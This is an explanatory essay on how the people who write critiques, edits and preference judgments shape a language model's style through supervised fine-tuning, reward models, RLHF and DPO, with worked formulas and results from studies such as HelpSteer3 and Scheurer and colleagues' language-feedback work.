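# How the style and expertise of feedback writers shape a model's character

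## Who writes feedback on a model's answers, and how is it used?

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. At that point, the model has no settled way of answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference that later training makes. The raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1, prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, gives the right name, then continues with scraps of web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a model with further training, stops after giving the name and the dates of two terms.

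Much of this further training, called post-training, uses feedback from people. They write ideal answers, choose between answers, comment on them and correct them. Each person has a way of writing and some opinions about what makes a good answer, and some of this may end up in the model.

Model character means the stable traits of a model's answers, such as tone, confidence, length and the values it expresses, but not its abilities. An imprint is a trait we can trace to the particular people who wrote or rated the model's feedback. A model can have a strong character without an imprint. For example, if almost any group would have trained it to be chatty, we can't trace its chattiness to the particular group that did.

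### The people

A rater scores answers or chooses between them, and a feedback writer writes comments, edits, rubrics or instructions for training. One person often does both jobs, and the people who do them fall into three loose groups.

Crowdworkers are paid raters or writers whom a developer recruits through an online platform without requiring special knowledge. OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical reading of the project, the contractors came through Upwork and Scale AI, and the researchers labeled sensitive material themselves to measure how closely the contractors agreed with them. Some of the researchers' own judgment therefore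 entered the process before training began.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a much larger group of 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The organizers told them to judge by their own opinion. Projects often give raters an annotation guideline instead, with written instructions on how to judge answers and phrase comments. When raters follow a guideline, their feedback partly reflects the judgment of whoever wrote it. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow such instructions or their own values.

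Domain experts are raters or writers whom a developer picks for their training in the subject of the task, such as physicians or programmers. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which supplies such people to AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". The report follows a former freelance journalist and content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on one project. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a long list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Her next job was to assess a chatbot's conversations with real users, partly on whether its tone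 was suitable. "Expert" is a loose term here. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) counts laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among these workers.

The developers' own researchers are probably the smallest group, and they may have the most influence. They write the guidelines, choose whom to hire and decide what the model should aim for. Some also write descriptions of the character they want and have a model generate and rank the training examples.

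A model can also replace the human raters. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a model costs less than a cent. When a model does the rating, people influence the ratings mainly by choosing the principles and rubrics it applies and by training it.

Outsiders mostly cannot tell who did which part of the feedback work on a particular commercial model. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents described the form of the rating task fairly openly but included little on how the companies selected and trained the raters, or on how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing that review, dates the near-absence of information on raters' backgrounds to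 the period after 2022. It compares building a feedback dataset to running a survey, where a narrow or opaque sample can bias everything that depends on it. Open projects help only somewhat. There are large public datasets, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, but as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose makers released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

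### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a model produces two answers. Answer A is "Three to four days in a sealed container." Answer B is "It depends on several things, but cooked rice generally keeps for three to four days if you cool it quickly and seal it."

A rater compares the two answers and picks B because its advice about cooling is useful. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one as preference data. Some interfaces also let the rater record how strongly they prefer the winner or add notes. Anthropic's early system had eight levels of preference, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced these to a win or loss for training.

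A feedback writer then adds a critique, a written comment on what is good or bad about an answer and often how to improve it: "Good point about cooling, but don't open with a hedge. Give the number first." A hedge is wording that signals uncertainty or qualifies a claim. An editor uses the critique to revise the answer to "Three to four days, if you cool it quickly and seal it."

These people have sent conflicting signals about hedging. Choosing B favors the whole answer, including the opening that the critic objected to and the editor removed. Which signal the model learns from depends on the training method.

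Supervised fine-tuning uses the edited text, or an ideal answer that someone wrote from scratch. It trains the model to predict that exact wording, one word fragment at a time, until similar text becomes more likely in the model's own answers.

A reward model uses the choice. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. Developers fit it to preference data with the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the probability of choosing one answer over another the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

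P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a rater prefers B is 0.5. If B's reward is one point higher, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is two points higher, about 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns higher probabilities to the choices raters made. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so if they often pick answers that open with a hedge, the reward model can learn to score hedges highly, even if the raters chose those answers for other reasons.

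In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model toward answers that score well. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for human-written demonstrations and 33,000 for rankings. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so rankings from a few dozen people steered the model on prompts they had never judged.

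Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. For each answer, it takes the probability under the model in training and divides it by the probability under a frozen copy of the earlier model. The logarithm of that ratio, times a constant β, serves as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Say β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of B and halved that of A. The formula then gives B only about a 0.53 chance of being preferred, so training keeps raising B's probability relative to A's. Lambert points out that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected one falling further, and that some of the lost probability may go to text no rater saw.

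### Wording and judgment

A person who gives feedback can pass on both their wording (how they write) and their judgment (what they choose) to the model. Forms of feedback differ in how much of each they carry.

| Form of feedback | What training uses | Whose wording the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Choice or score | Which answer won, or its score | That of the answers, which a model usually wrote |
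| Ideal answer | The full text | The writer's |
| Edit | The corrected text | Partly the editor's |
| Critique | Often a revision that a model makes from it, sometimes the comment itself | The revising model's, or the writer's |
| Rubric | Scores that a grader, often another model, gives against the criteria | That of the model in training |
| Annotation guideline | Nothing directly; it steers the people who do the rest | None |

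A model that hedges a lot may have learned to do so from writers who hedge in their own prose, or from raters who write bluntly but still pick the cautious answer. The output could look the same in both cases, but the remedies would differ, because hiring blunter writers doesn't change which answers the raters pick.

Far more feedback data consists of judgments than of written explanations. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, found that most datasets held rankings or numbers, although people prefer giving richer feedback to labeling. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) collected both kinds of data. Its team recruited people with a software background through Prolific and showed them pairs of short programs that solved the same problem in different styles, such as with more or fewer comments. On a six-point scale,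 73 of these experts made roughly 8,800 judgments. Written explanations came from 26 experts and covered 514 snippets, and the team had to filter out people who might offload the writing, presumably to a chatbot. The annotation work did not involve training a model on either kind of data.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two raters cannot agree, a model can learn little from their choices except noise. Raw agreement can mislead, though, because two people tossing coins would agree on half the items. *TaP* (2025), which is about generating preference data automatically, reports that human raters made the same choice on close to 80% of 300 sampled items, with no critiques involved. That rate is less impressive when compared with the 50% expected by chance.

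Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p₀ for the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ for the share on which they would agree by chance,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, two raters might compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80. If each picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

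If we label the same choices by length instead of position, and both raters picked the longer answer 80 times, chance agreement becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa drops to 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. The choices are the same, but the calculation now accounts for the fact that two people who both like long answers will often agree without looking at anything else. A reward model can still learn that shared taste, even when kappa is modest, and a high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right.

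### Three strengths of evidence

The evidence that a model takes after its feedback writers or raters varies widely in quality. A correlation in the data is the weakest kind. If raters choose the longer answer in most pairs, they may like length, or longer answers may contain more of what the user needed. The correlation also describes the raters as a group and doesn't isolate any individual's influence.

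Differences between raters are better evidence that their own tastes affect their choices. If physicians and crowdworkers compare the same pairs of answers and the physicians pick the shorter one more often, the difference can't come from the answers themselves. It may still not affect the model, because training usually pools choices from many people and individual tastes can cancel out.

The strongest evidence that feedback writers leave an imprint on a model is a difference between models trained on different people's feedback. To test for this directly, an experimenter has to start from one model, keep the prompts and the method fixed, change only the people, and compare the resulting models. Each version needs more than one training run, because two runs on identical data also differ a little.

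Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on demonstrations and rankings from a single pool of contractors. They also asked labelers who had produced no training data to compare its answers with those of the older GPT-3, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training labelers did. This is good evidence that the model had become more useful to people outside the original group, but weak evidence about whether the training labelers' own tastes had shaped it. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people with quite different tastes could agree on the model that followed them. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", which is plausible, but they had no model trained on another group's feedback to compare it with.

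## How can a writer's habits get into the model?

The critique of the rice answer was "Good point about cooling, but don't open with a hedge. Give the number first." It contains a judgment, that numbers should come before hedges, and a manner, a little praise followed by two short orders. Developers can have the model revise its answer using the comment, then train it on the revision. They can also train the model to predict the comment word by word, or discard the comment and keep only a record of which answer was preferred. The judgment can reach the model in all three cases, but the manner mostly can't unless the model trains on the comment itself.

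### Training on the revised answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) trained a model with only 100 critiques, which they wrote themselves. They had InstructGPT summarize Reddit posts, then use the critique of each summary to write 20 revisions. They used text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, to choose the revision closest to the critique, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those written by Reddit users about 51% of the time, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the gap is only suggestive.

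This way of picking revisions favored those that echoed the critique, so the critique directly influenced the training text. The method suited the researchers' critiques because they usually described what a better summary would contain. It would work poorly with a critique like "don't open with a hedge", since no good answer about rice resembles that sentence.

A year later the group scaled the method up and named it imitation learning from language feedback. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, describe the procedure as follows:

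1. A model writes an answer y to a prompt x.
2. A person writes a critique c of that answer.
3. A model receives x, y and c and writes several revisions, five in this case.
4. A model picks the revision y′ that best takes up the critique. It answers a yes-or-no question about each revision, and the probability of "yes" serves as the score.
5. Fine-tuning trains the original model to produce y′ from x alone.

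The last step maximizes the average of

log π(y′ | x)

where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the revision when it has only the prompt. The critique c does not appear in the formula. The model never has to produce the critique or respond to it, so the writer affects training only through the revision.

The critiques came from 31 annotators supplied by the data-labeling company Surge AI. They wrote about 5,000 critiques for training, each describing the most important shortcoming of a summary in whatever words they chose. The critiques averaged about 20 tokens (word fragments), and 77% of them concerned how well the summary covered the post.

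The model's revisions often failed to fix the main problem raised in the critique. Crowdworkers judged that the chosen revision fixed it 57.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a randomly chosen revision that used the critique. Revisions written without any critique fixed it 30.8% of the time, because the model improved the summary in general. The critique therefore added about 19 percentage points, and the selection step added another 8. The annotators had also written an ideal summary of each post, and these fixed the problem 74.0% of the time. In this project, people's own writing reflected their judgment more reliably than a model's response to their critique did.

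The prose of the revisions was closer to a model's than to a person's. Scheurer and colleagues measured each kind of text's negative log-likelihood under GPT-3, which is lower for text the model is more likely to generate. It was 1.19 for the unrevised summaries, 1.37 for the revisions and 1.61 for the annotators' own summaries. Some of the revisions' increase over the unrevised summaries presumably comes from the content that critics asked for. A writer who wanted their own phrasing in the model would do better to write the summary than to critique one.

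Fine-tuning on revisions also produced slightly better summaries. Evaluators preferred them to the annotators' summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after fine-tuning on the annotators' summaries and 27.3% after fine-tuning on unrevised summaries. The evaluators ranked quality and did not check whether the model had picked up anyone's style.

Researchers wrote the critiques in one project, and annotators wrote them in the other. With the annotators' more varied comments, picking revisions by their similarity to the critique worked no better than picking at random (48.3%). 100 of the researchers' critiques had been enough to beat the instruction-tuned model that wrote the original summaries, but 100 of the annotators' critiques were not. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the difference in critiques explains much of this. They had also changed how they picked revisions and who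 evaluated the results, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two groups of writers. Still, it suggests that how well a training method works can depend on how people phrase their critiques.

#### Rewarding the revision

Plain imitation treats every chosen revision as equally worth copying. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward. An automated judge, a large Qwen3 model, wrote the critiques, and the learner was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Because no human wrote the critiques, the experiments test the training methods but can't show how a human writer's habits get into a model.

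In the method they call self-distillation, the learner makes eight attempts at each prompt, receives a critique of each attempt and writes a revision. Every attempt and revision gets a reward R between 0 and 1. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each revision, given only the original prompt, by following the gradient of

(R(x, y′) − b) · log π(y′ | x)

where b is the average reward of the eight first attempts, and training treats the bracket as a fixed weight. Suppose two of the eight first attempts were correct, so b is 0.25. A correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely. An incorrect one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely.

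If b came from the revisions instead of the first attempts, every weight would be zero whenever all eight revisions were right, and the model would learn nothing from them. When critiques work well enough that 95% of revisions are right, this would happen for about two-thirds of prompts (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Copying only the correct revisions, which is close to the older imitation method, also did worse in their tests.

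Whether a critic's habits get into the model depends a lot on whether this method corrects for the critique's influence on the revision. The model writes the revision after receiving a critique, but training changes what it writes without one. A standard correction would multiply each revision's training weight by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. The expected update would then be the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts, so the critic's habits could get through only if the reward favored them.

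Song and colleagues leave the correction out because it makes training unstable. On one mathematics test, the logarithm of the ratio averaged about 142 over a whole answer, far too large to work with. They consider the resulting bias mild, which seems fair if the aim is a better test score. But the bias can also let a writer's habits into the model. Revisions usually get higher rewards than first attempts, so their weights are positive on average, and training pushes the model toward whatever tends to come with a revision, which could include a tone or layout that the reward doesn't measure.

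The instructions tell the revising model to write a fresh solution, to use the critique only for correctness, clarity and reasoning, and not to mention the critique or the revision. This should keep phrases about "applying the critique" out of the solution, but it probably won't keep out a critic's preference for, say, numbered steps.

A critic's exact words can still get into the model if the revising model copies them. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) reports an extreme case. Researchers trained an automated critic purely on whether its advice led to success, and on tasks that a model could solve in one pass, the critic could learn to write out the whole solution for the answering model to copy. The answering model was frozen, so its weights didn't change, but a model later trained on such answers would be learning from the critic's prose. People also supply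 text to copy, on a smaller scale, whenever they include a suggested sentence in a critique.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) applies training on revisions beyond puzzles and summaries, to make models better at simulating people. As in self-distillation, the model is meant to keep the improvement when no critique is available.

### Training on the critique's own words

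The most direct path for a writer's phrasing is to make the model predict the critique. Song and colleagues call this feedback modeling. The model receives the prompt x, the answer y and an instruction to write a critique, and training penalizes it according to how unlikely it found the real critique c:

L = −log π(c | t(x, y))

Here t is the template that turns the prompt and answer into a request for a critique. Where there are several rounds of critique, the loss adds up over the rounds. Training then maximizes

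J − λL

where J is the expected total reward of the model's answers and λ sets how much predicting the critique counts. In these experiments λ was 0.2.

The probability of a critique is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every word affects the loss. If a writer opens each critique with "Good point" and the model gives that opening a probability of 0.01, the opening adds 4.6 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 0.7. The same calculation applies to words that identify an error and to words that are just the writer's way of talking.

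Training directly teaches the model to write critiques when the template asks for one. The model uses the same weights for its ordinary answers, so habits from the critiques, such as opening with "Good point", could appear there too, but they won't necessarily.

Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect at least some effect on the shared machinery. They analyze a simplified version of early training in which the model's answers stay fixed and only its internal features change. They look at the features that reward alone would barely change. After T steps, the expected squared change in these features is

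ρ²λ²(T·v + T²·m²)

where ρ is the step size, v measures how much the updates vary from one critique to the next, and m is the size of the average update. The average update reflects systematic differences between the critic's comments and the model's predictions. After 100 steps, the varying part has a multiplier of 100 and the consistent part a multiplier of 10,000.

This suggests that a phrase a writer uses in every critique matters far more than an occasional flourish. But the formula gives only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers will sound like the critic. The consistent part should also shrink as the model gets better at predicting the critiques.

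More obviously, the critic's manner can reach users when a model that has learned to predict critiques also critiques and revises its own drafts. Song and colleagues let their model do this for up to five rounds, and its accuracy rose before leveling off. In that setup, the learned critiques help shape the final answer each time someone uses the model.

The main results are for first attempts, made without a critique. The puzzle and mathematics rows show accuracy from 0 to 1, and the writing rows show an automated judge's score from 1 to 10.

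| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward, with critiques shown for a second attempt | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics, trained on DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing tasks) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

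Only showing the model critiques during training barely improved its first attempts on most tasks, though the model got better at using a critique when it had one. Both new methods did better, with a very large gain on the logic puzzles and smaller gains in mathematics. The writing scores are harder to interpret because a model can raise them by writing better or by matching the judge's taste more closely.

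The team also replaced the critiques with a single sentence telling the model whether its previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. These experiments measured only task scores. Testing whether the wording also mattered would require changing the critiques' tone while keeping their content fixed, then looking for that tone in the trained model's answers.

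Scheurer and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with human critiques. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the critique and then the revision. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the annotators' summaries 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for a model fine-tuned on revisions alone. (The 36.0% differs from the 31.3% above because it comes from a separate round of evaluation.) The researchers attributed the drop to the difficulty of learning to write both, and thought a better model or more data might fix it. They didn't test whether the generated critiques sounded like the annotators, a question that models trained on human critiques could help answer.

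When a critic is automated, the habits a model could pick up from it come partly from whoever wrote the critic's instructions. Song and colleagues told their judge, when it graded mathematics and logic, to keep each critique under 200 words and end with a fixed sentence giving the verdict. A model trained to predict such critiques should learn the closing sentence quickly. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) uses a prompt that tells its critic to point out only problems and give no praise or encouragement. If a model learned to be curt from that critic's text, the trait would trace back to the person who wrote the prompt. When developers have a model write critiques under a constitution, a written set of principles, the people who wrote the constitution have some of the same influence.

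### Training on a choice

Choices are faster to collect than critiques. Annotators in the 2023 summarization project took about a minute to compare two summaries and three minutes to write a critique. But if a developer keeps only the choices, the raters' writing style, whether chatty or curt, is lost. The choices still reflect the raters' taste in answers, and training can make that taste much stronger in the model than it was in the raters.

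Suppose raters compare answers that are equally good but written in two styles, and they choose style S over style T 52.4% of the time. Researchers have measured leans this slight in real preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward that produces this split is

r(S) − r(T) = ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

That is far smaller than the one-point and two-point differences in the earlier examples. But reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus the drift penalty, rather than reproducing the raters' 52:48 split. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

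With only two possible answers, the optimum is easy to find. Let q be the starting model's probability of writing in style S and p the trained model's. The quantity to maximize is

p·r(S) + (1 − p)·r(T) − β[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (r(S) − r(T))/β

So training adds the reward difference, divided by β, to the log odds. By the same reasoning, with any number of answers, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Scheurer and colleagues use the same exponential form when they derive their method as a kind of Bayesian inference.

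If the two styles start out equally likely, the first term on the right is zero. With β at 0.1, the second term is 0.96, and the model ends up writing in style S about 72% of the time. With β at 0.05, the second term is 1.92 and the share is about 87%. The model would match the raters' nearly even 52:48 split only if β were 1. DPO has the same optimum if it fits the raters' choices exactly.

The result also depends on how often the model used style S before training. If it started at only 10%, the same training would take it to about 23% with β at 0.1 and 43% with β at 0.05. For each β, the odds would rise by the same factor as before, but the model would still use the raters' favorite style less than half the time.

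This calculation assumes that the reward model learns the difference of 0.096 accurately and that training runs until it reaches the optimum. Stopping early would leave the model closer to where it started. Some developers also rescale rewards before training, which has the same effect as changing β. The calculation doesn't describe the experiments of Song and colleagues, who used no KL penalty. Without one, the formula would set no limit on how often the model uses the favored style.

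The reward model's estimate of the difference might also be wrong. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of a 52.4% share is about 1.6 percentage points, so the raters could easily have no preference, or a slight preference for the other style. Training would amplify what the reward model had learned even if it was due to chance.

Differences in content can outweigh a difference in style. If an answer in style T earns one extra point for being more useful, the 0.096 for style hardly matters. The amplification appears when the model could say the same thing in either style, as it often can with tone and hedging. It also depends on raters favoring the style itself rather than something that tends to come with it, such as accuracy.

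Pooling raters can hide strong tastes. If half of them chose style S 60% of the time and the other half chose it 44.8% of the time, the overall share would be 52.4%. The model would then move toward S on every prompt, even though the second group leaned the other way. A slight majority of choices can therefore clearly change a model's style, but the change would reflect the pool as a whole, and probably no single rater would recognize their own habits in it.

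### Between the full critique and a bare choice

Some methods keep part of a critique. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns a critique into a score for each token in the answer. Tokens in passages the critique praises get +1, tokens in passages it faults get −1, and the rest get 0. For the rice answer, "It depends on several things" might get −1 and the advice about cooling +1, whereas choosing the whole answer over another would reward both.

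In this setup, a separate reward model trains on the critique's prose, not the model that writes the answers, because the reward model learns to write a critique along with the marks. Most of its training examples came from GPT-4o, so any style it picked up would mainly be GPT-4o's.

| What the model trains on | What can get through of the writer's judgment | What can get through of their phrasing |
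|---|---|---|
| A revision | Whatever the revision takes up | Only what the revising model copies |
| The critique's text | The verdict and the reasons for it | All of it, at least when the model writes critiques |
| Marks on parts of the answer | Which parts are good or bad, without the reasons | None |
| A choice or score | Which answer is better, without the reasons | None |

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of this field, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) similarly order training methods by how much of the feedback's original language survives. They warn that a model trained with full critiques in view may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. Methods that keep more of the language therefore also pass on more of the writer's mistakes.

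But how much of a critique is preserved in training doesn't determine how strongly it changes the model. A choice reveals almost nothing about the person who made it, yet a 52.4% preference in the choices can become a habit the model shows 87% of the time. A critique might pass on a writer's exact phrasing but have little effect on what the model writes outside its own critiques.

Developers can also combine these methods. Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned a model on revisions, had it write 64 summaries of each post and picked one using a reward model trained on the annotators' choices. Evaluators preferred the picks to the annotators' own summaries 50.8% of the time. The rate was 36.0% for fine-tuning on revisions alone, and 45.1% when the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the instruction-tuned model that wrote the original summaries. The fine-tuned model and the reward model seem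 to have learned partly different things from the critiques and the choices, although the same annotators supplied both. But the 45.1% comes from a different model than the one fine-tuned on revisions, so comparing it with the 50.8% doesn't isolate what the critiques added.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses preference optimization to train the model on successful revisions. If such training pairs each revision with its own draft and always marks the revision as the winner, a critic's habitual complaint creates a preference far more lopsided than 52:48. For example, if a critic had every opening hedge removed, the hedged version would lose every time.

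## What do models learn from the wording of critiques?

Researchers have trained models on critiques from particular groups of people and looked at what those models write. This can show whether a model picks up a group's habits, but it can't fully separate the effect of the critiques' content from the effect of their wording. No published study seems to have isolated wording by rewriting the same critiques in different styles, training a model on each version and comparing the results.

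### Critiques with a fixed opening

The largest of these projects is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected critiques and edits from over 7,000 people in more than 80 countries and trained models on both. Each critique had to be in English, be 50 to 250 words long, and start with "The response is [grade] helpful", where the grade ranged from "not" to "perfectly". A critic of the rice answer would have had to start with "The response is mostly helpful" instead of "Good point about cooling", so the template removed some of the writers' own style before training began.

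Three to five people critiqued each answer. The team kept the three critiques whose grades agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken, and dropped cases where even those three disagreed widely. The team filtered by grades alone, but a writer much harsher than the others would still have lost more of their critiques. About 245,000 critiques remained, probably a few dozen per writer, so one person's phrasing could make up only a tiny part of the training data.

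The people who critiqued code and science answers were domain experts by a fairly loose standard, such as having an undergraduate degree in a related field or experience in software engineering. The table shows average lengths in characters. The only answers it includes are those that people later edited.

| Field | Critique | Answer before editing | Answer after editing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
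| General | 438 | 1,715 | 1,749 | +34 |
| Science and mathematics | 446 | 1,609 | 1,582 | −28 |
| Code | 519 | 2,244 | 3,026 | +782 |
| Languages other than English | 339 | 1,141 | 1,050 | −91 |

The average critique had a little over 70 words, assuming about six characters a word, and the average critique of an answer in another language had fewer than 60. Both are close to the 50-word minimum, so some writers might have written less without it. Wang and colleagues think the critiques of code were longer because people who check code find more concrete faults to report. If so, the length of those critiques reflects the task more than the writers' taste for long comments.

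A separate group of people edited the answers. For general prompts, 57% of the critics were in the United States and 3% in Mexico, compared with 40% and 44% of the editors. If a model trained on the edited answers had a regional habit of phrasing, the habit would more likely come from the editors, because the model learned to produce their sentences.

The 782 extra characters in edited code probably came from added comments, explanations and handling of unusual cases. The annotation guideline encouraged critics to mention whether code had enough comments. So the people who wrote the guideline, the critics who applied it and the people who typed the additions may all have contributed to the longer answers.

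Some editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they wanted. In one example, a user typed only "Tourism marriage", and a critic objected to a generic bullet point about "unique experiences" in the answer. A good edit removed that point and left the rest alone. A bad edit also removed it, but dropped another point that nobody had criticized and added advice about vendor prices and symbolic weddings. Bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same answers lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspect that editors who followed their own opinions preferred deleting because it was less work than writing.

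### What the trained critic and editor copied

The team fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to predict the human critiques. They fine-tuned a second copy to produce the edited text, given the conversation, the original answer and up to three critiques.

At first, the editing model returned the original answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the critiques pointed out clear faults. No human editor had done this. Most human edits kept most of the original words, so copying the whole answer was an easy way to predict the edited text. The team then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both unchanged answers and edits people had made on their own initiative. Reinforcement learning with this reward model ended the copying. It also deliberately discouraged the model from imitating the human editors' independent judgment.

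Some evidence suggests that the critic imitated its human writers. Wang and colleagues compared it with Nemotron, a different fine-tuned Llama of the same size that had not been trained on these critiques. Nemotron's critiques were around four to five times as long. Given a literature review about AI in patient care, Nemotron wrote labeled lists of strengths and weaknesses. The trained critic wrote plain paragraphs of 50 to 60 words, each with a grade, some praise and a mild complaint, much like the human examples. Both models opened their critiques with the fixed sentence, but this is weak evidence of imitation because the prompt asked for it. The comparison would be cleaner if Nemotron had been built on the same version of Llama as the critic.

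Many of the trained critic's comments described an answer's quality without suggesting any improvement. This may also come from the human data, since the guideline required people to say how helpful an answer was, not how to fix it. To find useful comments, the researchers generated more comments and favored those with words such as "however", "lack" and "improve".

The choice of critic strongly affected the length of the final answers. The table gives average lengths on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Nemotron wrote the first answer in every row.

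| Critic | Editor | Final answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,200 |
| Nemotron | Nemotron | 3,587 |
| Trained critic | Nemotron | 2,321 |
| Trained critic | Trained editor | 2,614 |
| None | Editor trained on the same edits, without critiques | 2,534 |

In the second and third rows, the same model wrote the first answer and edited it. Replacing Nemotron's critiques with the trained critic's made the final answers about 1,270 characters shorter. Nemotron's critiques often encouraged more detail, so the difference may come from that advice rather than the critiques' length. No training took place between these two rows, so they show how a critique affects a revision, not a lasting change in a model.

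In a more extreme case, the automated critic CritiqueLLM wrote all its critiques in Chinese. When Nemotron used these critiques to edit its answers, it switched to Chinese too, although the questions called for English. The researchers had to add an instruction to write in English. Evidently, a revising model can pick up features of a critique that are unrelated to the advice. A friendly or formal tone might carry over in the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

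They also trained models on the finished answers, so that the models would give similar answers with no critic present. The average answer from a small Llama model grew from 1,320 to 3,380 characters, and the average from the 70-billion-parameter Llama grew from 1,828 to 2,838. Training therefore gave the models a lasting tendency to write longer answers, but this tendency may not have come from the critiques. The training answers had started as Nemotron's, which were already longer than either Llama's, and a reward model had chosen among the edited versions.

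### Critics trained on other people's comments

In an earlier project, *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model at Meta to critique answers, using comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange and critiques from hired annotators. They found the online comments more varied and informative but also more informal, and adding the annotators' critiques improved the model. They compared the quality of the resulting critiques, so we can't tell whether a model trained on Reddit comments sounds more like Reddit. The two sources also covered different subjects, which would make any difference in tone hard to interpret.

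OpenAI's CriticGPT relied less on imitation. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert mistakes into code and describe them as if they had just found them. Contractors also rated competing critiques, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that would score well. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. This suggests the critic learned something besides the contractors' style, perhaps the preferences they showed in their ratings. The developers also partly controlled the length of CriticGPT's comments, because they could adjust how many problems a critique raised, trading missed mistakes against false alarms.

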